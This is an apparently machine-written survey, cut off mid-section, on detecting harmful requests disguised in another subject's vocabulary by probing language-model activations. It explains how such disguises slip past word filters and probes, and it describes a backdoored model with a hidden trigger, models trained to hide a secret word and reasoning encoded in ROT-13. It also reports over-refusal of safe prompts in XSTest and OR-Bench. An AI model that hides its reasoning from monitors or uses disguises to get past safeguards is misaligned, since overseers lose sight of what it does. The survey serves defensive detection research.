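# Detecting harmful intent behind a benign subject from a language model's internal representations

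## What domain substitution is and what a detector must read

Domain substitution means writing a request about one subject in the vocabulary of another. The subject the text appears to be about is its surface domain, and the subject it is really about is its target domain. Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and some add a separate detector that screens each request. Domain substitution makes both safeguards harder to build.

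A filter that looks for suspicious words can use only the surface domain. A language model may also work out the target domain as it processes the text. If it does, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer should contain some trace of that domain, and interpretability researchers have tools for reading such numbers. Experiments are needed to show whether those tools can recover a hidden subject or its harmfulness.

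### Two subjects in one text

Suppose some friends plan a surprise party by writing to one another as if they were running a building project: "Crew on site by six. Keep the client away until handover, and no lights before then." The client is the guest of honour, the crew are the guests, the site is somebody's living room, and handover is the moment when everyone shouts. The way the words are combined gives the party away, though no single word does, because builders rarely hide in the dark from a client.

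The idea of two paired domains comes from the study of metaphor. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson wrote in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that the essence of metaphor is "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993) describes metaphor as a mapping from a source domain to a target domain. When love is described as a journey, the lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to their vehicle, their common goals to destinations and their difficulties to obstacles. Lakoff treats this whole set of correspondences as the metaphor, and phrases like "dead-end street" as expressions of it. The mapping also carries inferences. Travellers in a stuck vehicle can repair it, sit in it or get out, and lovers in a stalled relationship have the same three options. Because inferences carry over, a friend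 who knows about the party can work out without a key that "the crane is running late" means something large that the plan depends on has not arrived, probably the cake.

Lakoff's source domain, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner called the base, is the surface domain of a disguised text. Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) argues that people interpreting an analogy discard most attributes of the objects and keep the relations between them. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system, such as a causal one. When an atom is compared to the solar system, "revolves around" and "attracts" carry over to the electron and the nucleus, but the sun's yellowness and heat do not. In the party messages, the hard hats do not carry over, but "must arrive before" and "must not find out until" do. So most of what survives of the target domain is relational, and the nouns that a word filter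 would look for belong to the surface domain.

Flusberg and Matlock (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Metaphor*, report the criticism that Lakoff and Johnson's account draws conclusions about thought from evidence about language and leaves the mental processing vague. Most of this dispute doesn't affect domain substitution, which borrows only the two domains and the correspondences between them. According to one rival account, however, people process a new metaphor as an analogy, aligning the two domains piece by piece, and process a familiar one more directly, as a category they already know. If so, an improvised disguise would be harder to interpret than established slang, at least for people.

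Domain substitution is only one way of hiding a meaning. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the coded language of social media into 11 classes, including altered spellings, sound-alikes, emoji and metaphor. The scheme deliberately leaves out the writer's purpose and the topic. The same separation is useful for domain substitution. The term describes how someone worded a text, whatever their reason, so it also applies to the friends with their building site.

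### From text to a score

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe each layer as adding to a running total. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a small neural network, the MLP, transforms the result at each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the list after layer ℓ is

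*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space. In chatbots of the usual design, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so it cannot reflect a clue that comes later. In disguised text, the detail that reveals the intent may come at the end, which is one reason researchers often read activations at the last token.

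A direction is a vector in this space along which some property of the input varies. The dot product *v*·*h* measures how far an activation *h* lies along a direction *v*. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A given concept may not have a direction of its own. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts have directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

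A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations while the model itself stays fixed. One of the simplest kinds needs only two averages. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies it to a harmless property. The researchers took activations for 1,600 grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. A new sentence counted as grammatical if its dot product with the difference came out above zero. For harmful requests the recipe is the same:

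*v* = (mean harmful − mean harmless) / (length of that difference)

*s*(*x*) = *v*·*h*(*x*)

flag the request *x* if *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold.

Dividing by the length only fixes the scale of the scores. The name for this is a difference-of-means probe, or mass-mean probe.

The common alternative to the difference of means is logistic regression, which adjusts the direction until it separates the training examples as well as possible. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains how this can miss the truth direction. If activations also vary along an unrelated direction that is not quite perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The difference of means avoids this tilt because the unrelated variation averages out in both groups. In the paper's experiments, the difference of means classified about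 as well as logistic regression and found directions with more causal influence on the model's output.

But the argument assumes that the other property varies independently of the label. In a typical collection of harmful and harmless requests, alarming vocabulary appears in the harmful requests and hardly at all in the harmless ones, so it does not average out, and the difference of means contains it.

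### Ranking prompts and choosing a threshold

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three harmful prompts score 5, 4 and 2 and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs, and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

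A working detector also needs a threshold. With the threshold at 2.5, the detector catches two of the three harmful prompts and flags one of the three harmless ones, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is one third. If every score rose by 10, which could happen if the prompts came from a different source with a different style, the order would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.89, but the old threshold would flag all six prompts.

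*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The paper recommends recalibrating and measuring the false-positive rate on one's own data.

Even a small false-positive rate can be too large when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, then out of 100,000 prompts it flags 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged prompt in twelve is harmful.

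AUROC also averages over the whole test set, so it can hide a failure on disguised requests. Suppose one harmful prompt in fifty is disguised, every disguised prompt scores below every harmless one, and the probe ranks everything else perfectly. The AUROC is then 0.98, even though the probe misses every disguised prompt.

A high AUROC also doesn't show what the direction measures. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden policy of misbehaving when a trigger appeared in its input. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a difference-of-means detector from "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. They used no examples of the trigger or the misbehaviour, yet the detector identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. Their explanation was that triggered and ordinary inputs lay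 so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

### Understanding, judging and refusing

Anyone who tests a detector on disguised requests has three questions to keep apart:

- Does the model work out the target domain?
- Does it represent the target as harmful?
- Does it refuse?

People and language models do not always recognise the target domain behind the surface subject. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes a study in which participants had to argue a point by analogy and could draw on films they had seen. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when the two shared relations but no surface resemblance. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses "trigger words", such as "arm", that can lead a model to interpret a metaphor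 in terms of war even when the context does not support it. In the paper's own tests, some word associations stayed the same regardless of context, which may help models interpret stock metaphors but hinder them with new ones.

Language models detect coded language better than word counts do. Firoozfar and colleagues asked three language models whether social media posts contained coded language. With the 11 classes of coded language described in the prompt, the models were right on 83% to 84% of 2,000 posts, while two classifiers trained on words and letter sequences were right on about 68%. Answering "no" every time would have scored 55%. The posts covered every class, so we can't tell much from these figures about metaphor on its own. The models were also instructed to look for a hidden meaning, and a disguised request includes no such instruction.

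A useful answer doesn't show that the model represented the hidden subject either. If the friends ask "How do I keep the client off the site until six?", the model can give sensible advice about site visits, which they can translate back into advice about the party. The model can give that advice without representing the party, and in that case a detector can't find the party in its activations.

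A model might represent the target of a text without representing it as harmful, and so process the text as an ordinary question, perhaps because the surrounding vocabulary is so ordinary. A harmfulness probe works only if the model represents the target as harmful. A method that reads out the subject doesn't need the model to do this, but a person must then decide whether the subject is worrying, and many people ask about worrying subjects for good reasons.

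Counting refusals is a poor way to learn what a model has understood, because refusal is separate from understanding. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 chat model about good ways of killing time at the airport as part of *XSTest*, a set of test prompts. The model declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal, then listed some ways to pass the time, so it had understood the idiom despite first refusing. A model can presumably also register harm and still comply, and experiments have found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

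Barez and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. This is enough for a detector, which only needs the information to be present. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because the activations may encode it in a form the probe cannot pick up.

### Four kinds of request

A request's surface can be benign or alarming and its target harmless or harmful, which makes four combinations. Most training data covers only two of them, harmless requests that look benign and harmful requests that look alarming. *Skin-Deep* (2026) is typical in comparing 500 harmful requests from three well-known safety benchmarks with 500 benign instructions from two general collections. It matches the two groups by token count, which prevents a probe from relying on length but doesn't match their vocabulary.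 *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) covers a wider range of malicious inputs, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions planted in a model's input), but scores all of them against one shared pool made up largely of ordinary chat and instructions. Harmless requests that sound alarming are rare in such a pool, and neither paper deliberately collects harmful requests with an innocent surface.

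A toy example in two dimensions shows what can follow. Let the first number of an activation record the surface, −2 for benign and +2 for alarming, and let the second record the target, −1 for harmless and +1 for harmful. Train a difference-of-means probe on plain harmless requests at (−2, −1) and openly harmful ones at (2, 1). The difference is (4, 2), and dividing by its length gives the direction (2, 1)/√5. The probe then gives these scores:

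| Request | Surface | Target | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | alarming | harmful | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| Alarming but harmless | alarming | harmless | (2, −1) | 1.34 |
| Disguised harmful | benign | harmful | (−2, 1) | −1.34 |
| Plain harmless | benign | harmless | (−2, −1) | −2.24 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1 on the two groups it was trained on. Any threshold low enough to catch the disguised requests lies below −1.34 and also flags every alarming but harmless request. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the AUROC falls to 0.75, and between disguised harmful and alarming harmless requests it is 0, which is worse than guessing. Logistic regression would not help, because it learns the same direction from these two groups.

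The 2 and the 1 are illustrative values, not measurements from a real model, and the result depends on them. If the target varied by ±2 and the surface by ±1, the disguised requests would score 1.34, the alarming harmless ones would score −1.34, and a threshold of zero would sort all four kinds correctly. So the practical question is how much of a real probe's direction comes from vocabulary, and there is evidence that a good deal of it can.

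Training the toy probe on openly harmful requests and alarming but harmless ones would also repair it. The two groups have the same surface value, so the difference between them is (0, 2) and the probe's direction is (0, 1). The probe then ranks disguised requests correctly, even though its training data contained none. This is the reason to use matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless request share topic and form. The repair works only because the toy model places a disguised request at +1 on the target axis. A model that missed the disguise would place the request at (−2, −1), the same point as the plain harmless requests, and no probe could separate them.

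### Test sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful

Two public benchmarks contain prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, and Röttger and colleagues wrote each one by hand as a single question. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or figures of speech. Others apply a violent verb to a harmless target, such as gutting a fish, or set the action in a video game. The rest ask for definitions or for private details of public or fictional figures, or ask about historical events or discrimination with a nonsensical element. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, which the researchers made by changing safe prompts as little as possible. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals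 to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the design to 580 prompts in 12 types and adds conversations of several turns.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger. A language model rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones that other models might still refuse, and about 80,000 were kept, in ten categories such as violence and privacy. About 1,000 of these form a hard subset that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, and 600 toxic prompts were included to catch models that answer everything. Part of the motive was that XSTest had become too easy, with Llama-3-70b answering nearly all of it properly. More recent results are consistent with this for some models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of XSTest's safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B misjudged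 0.44%. These figures measure refusals, however, and a probe can still flag a prompt that the model answers.

Some prompts that OR-Bench labels safe may be harmful. Three language model judges voted on whether each prompt was safe, and Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the prompts that passed were toxic. If a prompt failed the vote, a model without safety moderation answered it and the judges assessed the answer. *DDOR* (2026) objects that this second check judges the answer rather than the prompt, and reports finding a clearly unsafe question about illicit money in the hard subset. Such a prompt could well pass the check if the model answered evasively. The benchmark would then count a false positive when a detector correctly flagged the prompt.

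Neither benchmark is designed to cover harmful requests with a benign surface, so a good result on them is no evidence of how well a detector handles disguised requests. With a threshold of 1.8, the toy probe flags every openly harmful request and no alarming but harmless one, which is a perfect score on a test built like XSTest. Yet it misses every disguised request, since they all score more than three units below the threshold.

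## How models represent one idea in different words and forms

The toy example assumed that a model gives a disguised request the same target value as an open one. Whether real models do so depends on how much an idea's representation changes with its wording. Researchers have studied this mostly with harmless material such as antonyms, logic and metaphors.

### Paraphrase and translation

Paraphrasing is the smallest change in form. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a small set of features from a large dictionary, to compare sentences. An English sentence and its paraphrase shared 53% of their combined features, against 25% for two unrelated sentences. In larger models the overlap fell equally for both kinds of pair, so the gap was about 28 percentage points in both the smallest model (270 million parameters) and the largest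 (27 billion). Paraphrases are clearly recognisable by this measure, though nearly half of the features differ.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that paraphrases had dissimilar activations in early layers and similar ones in central layers, which is a reason to place a probe near the middle of the model. Translation had a modest effect in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which probed for relations between things. Translating the query into Spanish or Italian lowered the probe's score by 12.5 points on average in Gemma-2. In Llama-3.1, only Italian lowered it, by 6.7 points.

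### Heads that drive answers and heads that track concepts

A stricter test changes the whole format of a prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) applied this test to four models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each prompt gave a few worked examples of one relation between words, then a query for the model to complete. The seven relations were antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. The three formats were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. Each relation had 50 prompts in each format, for a total of 1,050.

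The researchers examined attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention module, and ranked them in two ways.

Activation patching finds the heads that affect the answer. The researchers ran each model on clean prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" and stored each head's average output. They then ran it on corrupted prompts such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", where the examples no longer illustrate a relation. Inserting the stored output of one head *a* into the corrupted run gives that head's effect:

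effect(*a*) = *P*(correct answer, with *a*'s output replaced) − *P*(correct answer, with nothing replaced)

A head with a large effect pushes the model towards "dirty" even though the examples are useless. Opiełka and colleagues averaged each head's effect over relations and formats, then added up the outputs of the top-ranked heads. Such a sum is called a function vector.

Representational similarity analysis finds attention heads whose output depends on the relation in a prompt, such as antonymy, whatever the prompt's format. For each head, the researchers made a table of the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts, which is 1 if the outputs point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They made a second table with a 1 for pairs that share a relation and a 0 for all other pairs, then calculated the rank correlation between the two tables. A head scores high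 if two antonym prompts give similar outputs even when one is an open question and the other is multiple choice. Adding up the outputs of the top-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

In all four models, the five heads with the most effect on the answer and the five most stable across formats had none in common, and the two top-20 lists shared at most four. Each model has hundreds of heads or more, so two random sets of five would rarely overlap either. The result therefore means only that a head's effect on the answer is a poor guide to its stability. In the smaller Qwen model, the two top-100 lists shared 39 heads, so the separation is not complete.

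Function vectors mixed the relation with the format. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation and more weakly by format. This comparison favours concept vectors because the researchers used the same measure to select their heads, but a steering experiment gave a more independent check. The prompts mixed examples of antonyms with English-to-French translations and ended with a word such as "salty". Without steering, the larger Llama model gave the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. A function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, since the answers in those prompts begin with a bracket. Concept vectors raised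 the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when they came from English prompts, 54 when they came from French prompts and 35 when they came from multiple-choice prompts.

The small overlap matters when choosing which components a detector should use. Researchers often check a direction by steering with it, which favours components that work like function vectors. Such a component may encode "antonym in a multiple-choice question" but not the same relation in another format. A detector can use a component that is stable across formats even if it has little effect on the model's answer.

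The experiment provides limited evidence about disguised subjects, for two reasons. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that were stable across all seven relations, so they may have missed heads that specialise in one. Also, every format gives examples of the relation, whereas a disguised text leaves it implicit. Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, which suggests that they amplify a relation the model has already identified.

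### One inference in prose, code and mathematics

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, changed the form more drastically. They expressed 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens ("if it rains the ground is wet; it rains; therefore the ground is wet") and confounding variables, in English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured lists of steps. With three instances of each concept, this made 324 texts. They read the last token's activation in five base models (models without chat training) with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

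Researchers trained a probe to name the concept from texts in one form and tested it on texts in another. Its average accuracy ranged from 32.7% in GPT-2 XL, the oldest and smallest model, to 60.3% in Mistral-7B, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Yet representational similarity analysis on the same activations gave correlations of only 0.10 to 0.20 for shared concept, against 0.43 to 0.53 for shared form. By that measure, the activations group texts mainly by whether they are prose or code.

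Both results can hold because the two methods weight the parts of an activation differently. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is +10 for prose and −10 for code, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on which of two concepts the text expresses. The same concept in prose and in code lies 20 apart, while two different concepts in prose lie only 2 apart. Similarity analysis compares whole activations, so the difference in form dominates, and the correlation for shared concept in this example is exactly 0. The first number doesn't vary in the training data of a probe trained on prose alone, so the probe puts all its weight on the second and classifies code perfectly.

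Yuan and Su found a similar pattern in real activations. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each of 18 concepts across all its texts and forms, then kept the ten directions along which these averages differed most. In these ten dimensions, compared with the full 1,600 to 4,096, the correlation for shared concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, and the correlation for shared form fell to 0.12 or less.

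The correlations are also stronger than they look, because the maximum possible here is low. Each text shares its concept with only 17 of the other 323, so a fraction *p* = 0.053 of all pairs share a concept. The table marking which pairs do is almost all zeros, so it cannot correlate strongly with a finely graded ranking. Even if every same-concept pair were more similar than every other pair, the rank correlation would be about √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), or 0.39. The observed 0.10 to 0.20 is therefore a quarter to a half of the maximum, and the ten-dimensional figures come close to it. For shared form, the maximum is 0.64.

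To find the ten directions, Yuan and Su needed labelled examples of each concept in every form, but the developer of a detector may have no labelled examples of the disguise in question. When Yuan and Su found the directions using half of the concepts and tested the probe on the other half, its accuracy was 29% to 43%, which is still well above chance.

The model also represents some forms more similarly than others. When the researchers replaced the activation for mathematical notation with the one for English prose, the model kept 65% to 73% of its ten most likely next tokens, compared with 16% to 22% for Python. Part of the probe's success may come from names and symbols that recur across forms, since every text states its reasoning in full and the Python function in the published example is called "modus_ponens".

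### Words that take their meaning from context

In a disguised text, ordinary words stand for something else, so it matters how context changes the activation of a single word. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured this in 23 base models. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that drew attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. For each word they computed

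displacement(*w*) = *h*(*w* in the new sentence) − *h*(*w* in the neutral sentence).

The leading direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in these displacements, so a context did not push all words the same way. But the differences between words were systematic. Concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones, and words with many near neighbours in meaning moved less. Knowing which words move alike in one model also helped predict their displacements in another.

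So a detector cannot cancel the effect of context by subtracting one fixed vector. However, this experiment used only mild contexts, each of which emphasized one aspect of a word's usual meaning rather than giving it a new one.

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) gave words new meanings but measured only behaviour. They told one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to interpret one word as if it were another and then complete a sentence. They used 870 ordered pairs made from 30 everyday words. For instance, they told the model that "letter" means mouse and had it complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

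A single sentence between the instruction and the test could undo this. Without an instruction, the same sentences had little effect.

| Instruction | Sentence that follows | Effect on the instructed reading |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs. | almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs. | reversed |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs. | reversed |
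| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs. | weakened |

The model evidently kept adjusting its use of a redefined word as evidence came in. But the test measures which word the model produces, and Goworek and Dubossarsky point out that this need not match how it interprets the word. A word can become more likely simply because it appeared recently. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring activations. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal representation of an innocuous word can move towards a harmful meaning supplied by its context.

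The question asked about a text also changes how a model represents it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, recorded activations for the same texts and images under different prompts. For one set of 1,920 short stories, one prompt asked for the topic and another asked for the emotion. Across six models, prompting moved the activations of items with the same answer closer together. The effect was tiny in early layers and grew with depth. A shift shared by all items and a rotation explained much of the change, but a more general linear map was needed to recover the new arrangement almost fully. The shift can make a probe's threshold inaccurate, and the rotation can do the same to its direction. A disguised request asks its question in terms of the surface domain, so the activations presumably emphasize that domain too.

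### Metaphor inside the model

Metaphor is closer to domain substitution because it also involves two domains. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, looked for a direction that separates metaphorical from literal sentences in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used short, uniform sentences, such as "The welcome is warm" paired with a literal use of "warm". Activation patching suggested that the final full stop is one place where the models store whether a sentence is metaphorical, and the two kinds of sentence were more or less linearly separable there.

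Steering confirmed that the direction affects the output. When asked what "icy" means in a sentence about an icy pavement, Llama 3.1 8B first answered "extremely cold and slippery". Adding the difference of means changed its answer to "extremely cold and unfriendly". At the best strength, steering towards metaphor changed between 26% and 52% of literal explanations, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues also compared a subspace learned from eight domains together, including temperature, taste and texture, with subspaces learned from each domain alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, the joint subspace worked better in all eight domains. It had more training data, but with equal amounts it still did at least as well in six of the eight domains in Gemma 2 9B. The subspace therefore seems to capture figurativeness in general. A detector could use it to identify figurative text, but not what the text is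 about. Since everyday language is full of metaphors, flagging all figurative text would produce many false positives. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this interpretation. It found that metaphor changes how a model spreads its processing over the layers, and a comparison of sentences with matched meanings linked the effect to the figurative expression and not to the meaning alone.

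Models may process familiar figures of speech differently from improvised disguises. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) found that early layers retrieve an idiom's figurative meaning and later layers bring in the context. The model has no stored meaning to retrieve for an improvised disguise, so it has to work one out from context.

Ye and colleagues tested how well models do that with metaphors, examining only their outputs. They asked seven models to interpret metaphors and converted the answers into vectors with a separate embedding model. Two human-written interpretations and a literal paraphrase defined a plane, and an answer's distance from that plane measured how far it differed from the intended meaning. One model explained monks having "the honor of a lawyer" as a privilege of legal representation, when the metaphor was about how honourable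 the monks were. The distances have no absolute scale, but a human rater gave answers close to the plane an average of 1.96 on a three-point scale and distant ones 0.84.

In the test of lexical bias, each model gave 20 substitutes for a word, once with the word in its sentence and once with the word alone. An item scored 100% if the two lists shared any word, and otherwise it was scored by the similarity of their closest words. Average scores ranged from 65% to 82%. Two lists of 20 can easily share a word, so these scores are weak evidence that models neglect context. A third, more telling result is that all seven models recognised more metaphors when the researchers replaced the metaphorical word with one of the wrong part of speech. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, for example, rose from 29% to 46%. The models were apparently reacting partly to odd grammar, which a fluent disguised text would not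 contain.

### Why domain substitution is harder than paraphrase

A paraphrase still uses words related to its subject. "Hide in the living room before Anna gets home" and "be out of sight at Anna's by the time she's back" differ in most of their words, but both mention Anna, her home and hiding. The building-site version of the party mentions none of these. Even the metaphors in these experiments name their target, as in "The welcome is warm", which contains the word "welcome". *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) similarly distinguishes paraphrase from recognising that two stories have the same narrative function despite surface differences.

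Analogous stories come closest to domain substitution. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used sets of three stories: a source, an analogous story that shared few words with it, and a distractor that repeated many of its nouns but wasn't analogous. In Qwen2.5-14B, linear probes distinguished analogous pairs from distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. But a probe could have done this just by detecting repeated nouns, since the analogous stories shared few words with the source.

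Lee and colleagues avoided this weakness with a second measure, which counts, for each layer, the pairs of tokens, one from each story, in which each token is the other's closest match. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When the model chose the analogous story correctly, the source aligned better with that story than with the distractor, even though the distractor repeated the source's nouns. When the model chose wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. So the activations can reflect a correspondence between two domains that share few words, but shared words can also mask it. Behavioural results are consistent with this. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models as good as people at analogies between similar-looking stories, but often worse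 than chance when the stories came from different domains.

Even this test is easier than interpreting a disguised request, because the model was given both stories and told to compare them. A disguised request contains only the surface story, so the model has to supply the other domain from what it learned in training.

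## Reading an unstated subject from a model's activations

A harmfulness probe returns a score but doesn't identify the subject of a request. Several other methods turn activations into words or sentences, which could in principle name the real subject even when the text never mentions it. Some of these methods need no labelled examples of disguised requests. Researchers have tested them mostly on models that conceal something themselves, such as a secret word, which is a somewhat different problem from a user concealing the subject of a request.

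### The logit lens

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies the last layer's activation by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with an activation from an earlier layer:

1. Take a token's activation *h* at layer ℓ.
2. Normalise it, as the model does before its own output step.
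3. Multiply it by the output matrix *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit.
4. Apply softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities.
5. Read off the tokens with the highest probabilities.

In short, lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)).

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (2, 14), and the vocabulary has three words. A common way to normalise the activation is to divide it by its root mean square. Here that is √((4 + 196)/2) = 10, so the normalised activation is (0.2, 1.4).

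| Word | Row of the output matrix | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake | (1, 2) | 3.0 | 78% |
| Tuesday | (0, 1) | 1.4 | 16% |
| crane | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 6% |

If this activation came from the word "crane" in the messages about the surprise party, the lens would suggest that the model took "crane" to mean the cake.

The method can work because each layer adds to a running total, so a middle activation may already resemble the final one. But it is limited to single tokens, and a subject like "surprise party" needs at least two.

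### Sparse autoencoders

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are directions, and a weighted sum of them approximates the activation:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The directions *d* and the constant *b* are fixed after training, and nearly all the strengths *f* are zero for any one activation. Training rewards an accurate approximation that uses few directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a person or a model names each direction after training, by looking at the inputs where it is most active and noting what they have in common.

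A direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can stand for something that no single word expresses, which is an advantage over the logit lens. But the autoencoder can reveal a disguised subject only if its dictionary contains a direction for that subject and somebody has labelled that direction correctly.

### Recovering a secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on models trained to play a version of the party game Taboo. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret noun. Each copy gave hints about its noun but never said it, and did not confirm it even when a user guessed right. The noun appeared nowhere in the training conversations or the prompts, so each copy had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

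When one copy gave hints about "smile" without writing the word, the logit lens assigned "smile" a high probability in layers 30 to 37. To automate the search, Cywiński and colleagues averaged every token's probability at layer 32 over the whole response, removed the tokens the copy had written, and ranked the rest. They also applied a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 directions at the same layer, picked the directions with the highest average strength, and looked up the corresponding words.

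The researchers compared these methods with several that need no access to activations. For "forced" answers, they wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and let the model finish it.

| Method | Secret found at least once in ten attempts | Single attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Forced answer, before the game | 15% | 2% |
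| Forced answer, after three turns | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top direction | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five | 55% | 35% |

Both interpretability methods beat direct and adversarial prompting, but neither beat a second model, Gemma 3 12B, that only read the hints. The top-five figures also favor the interpretability methods, which had up to 50 guesses (five words in each of ten attempts), while the second model had ten. With one guess per attempt, the logit lens found 35% of the secrets and the second model found 95%.

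Cywiński and colleagues discount the second model's success because they doubt it would also succeed with a model hiding an objective. The comparison with a second model matters more for disguised requests, because if one model has inferred the target domain from the text, another of similar ability probably could too. An activation method therefore has to detect disguised requests that a model reading the text would miss, or detect the same ones with less compute.

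Removing the written words from the ranking would also work less well on a disguised request. In the party messages, it would remove "crane" and "site", but related words such as "scaffolding" and "concrete" could still rank highest. A Taboo model has no competing surface subject, because everything it writes in the game is about its secret word. It also needs to represent that word to give good hints, whereas a model can often answer a disguised request in terms of the surface subject alone.

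### Decoding reasoning written in a cipher

A longer hidden text gives the logit lens more to recover. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to write that reasoning in ROT-13. This cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "cake" becomes "pnxr". The final answers stayed in English.

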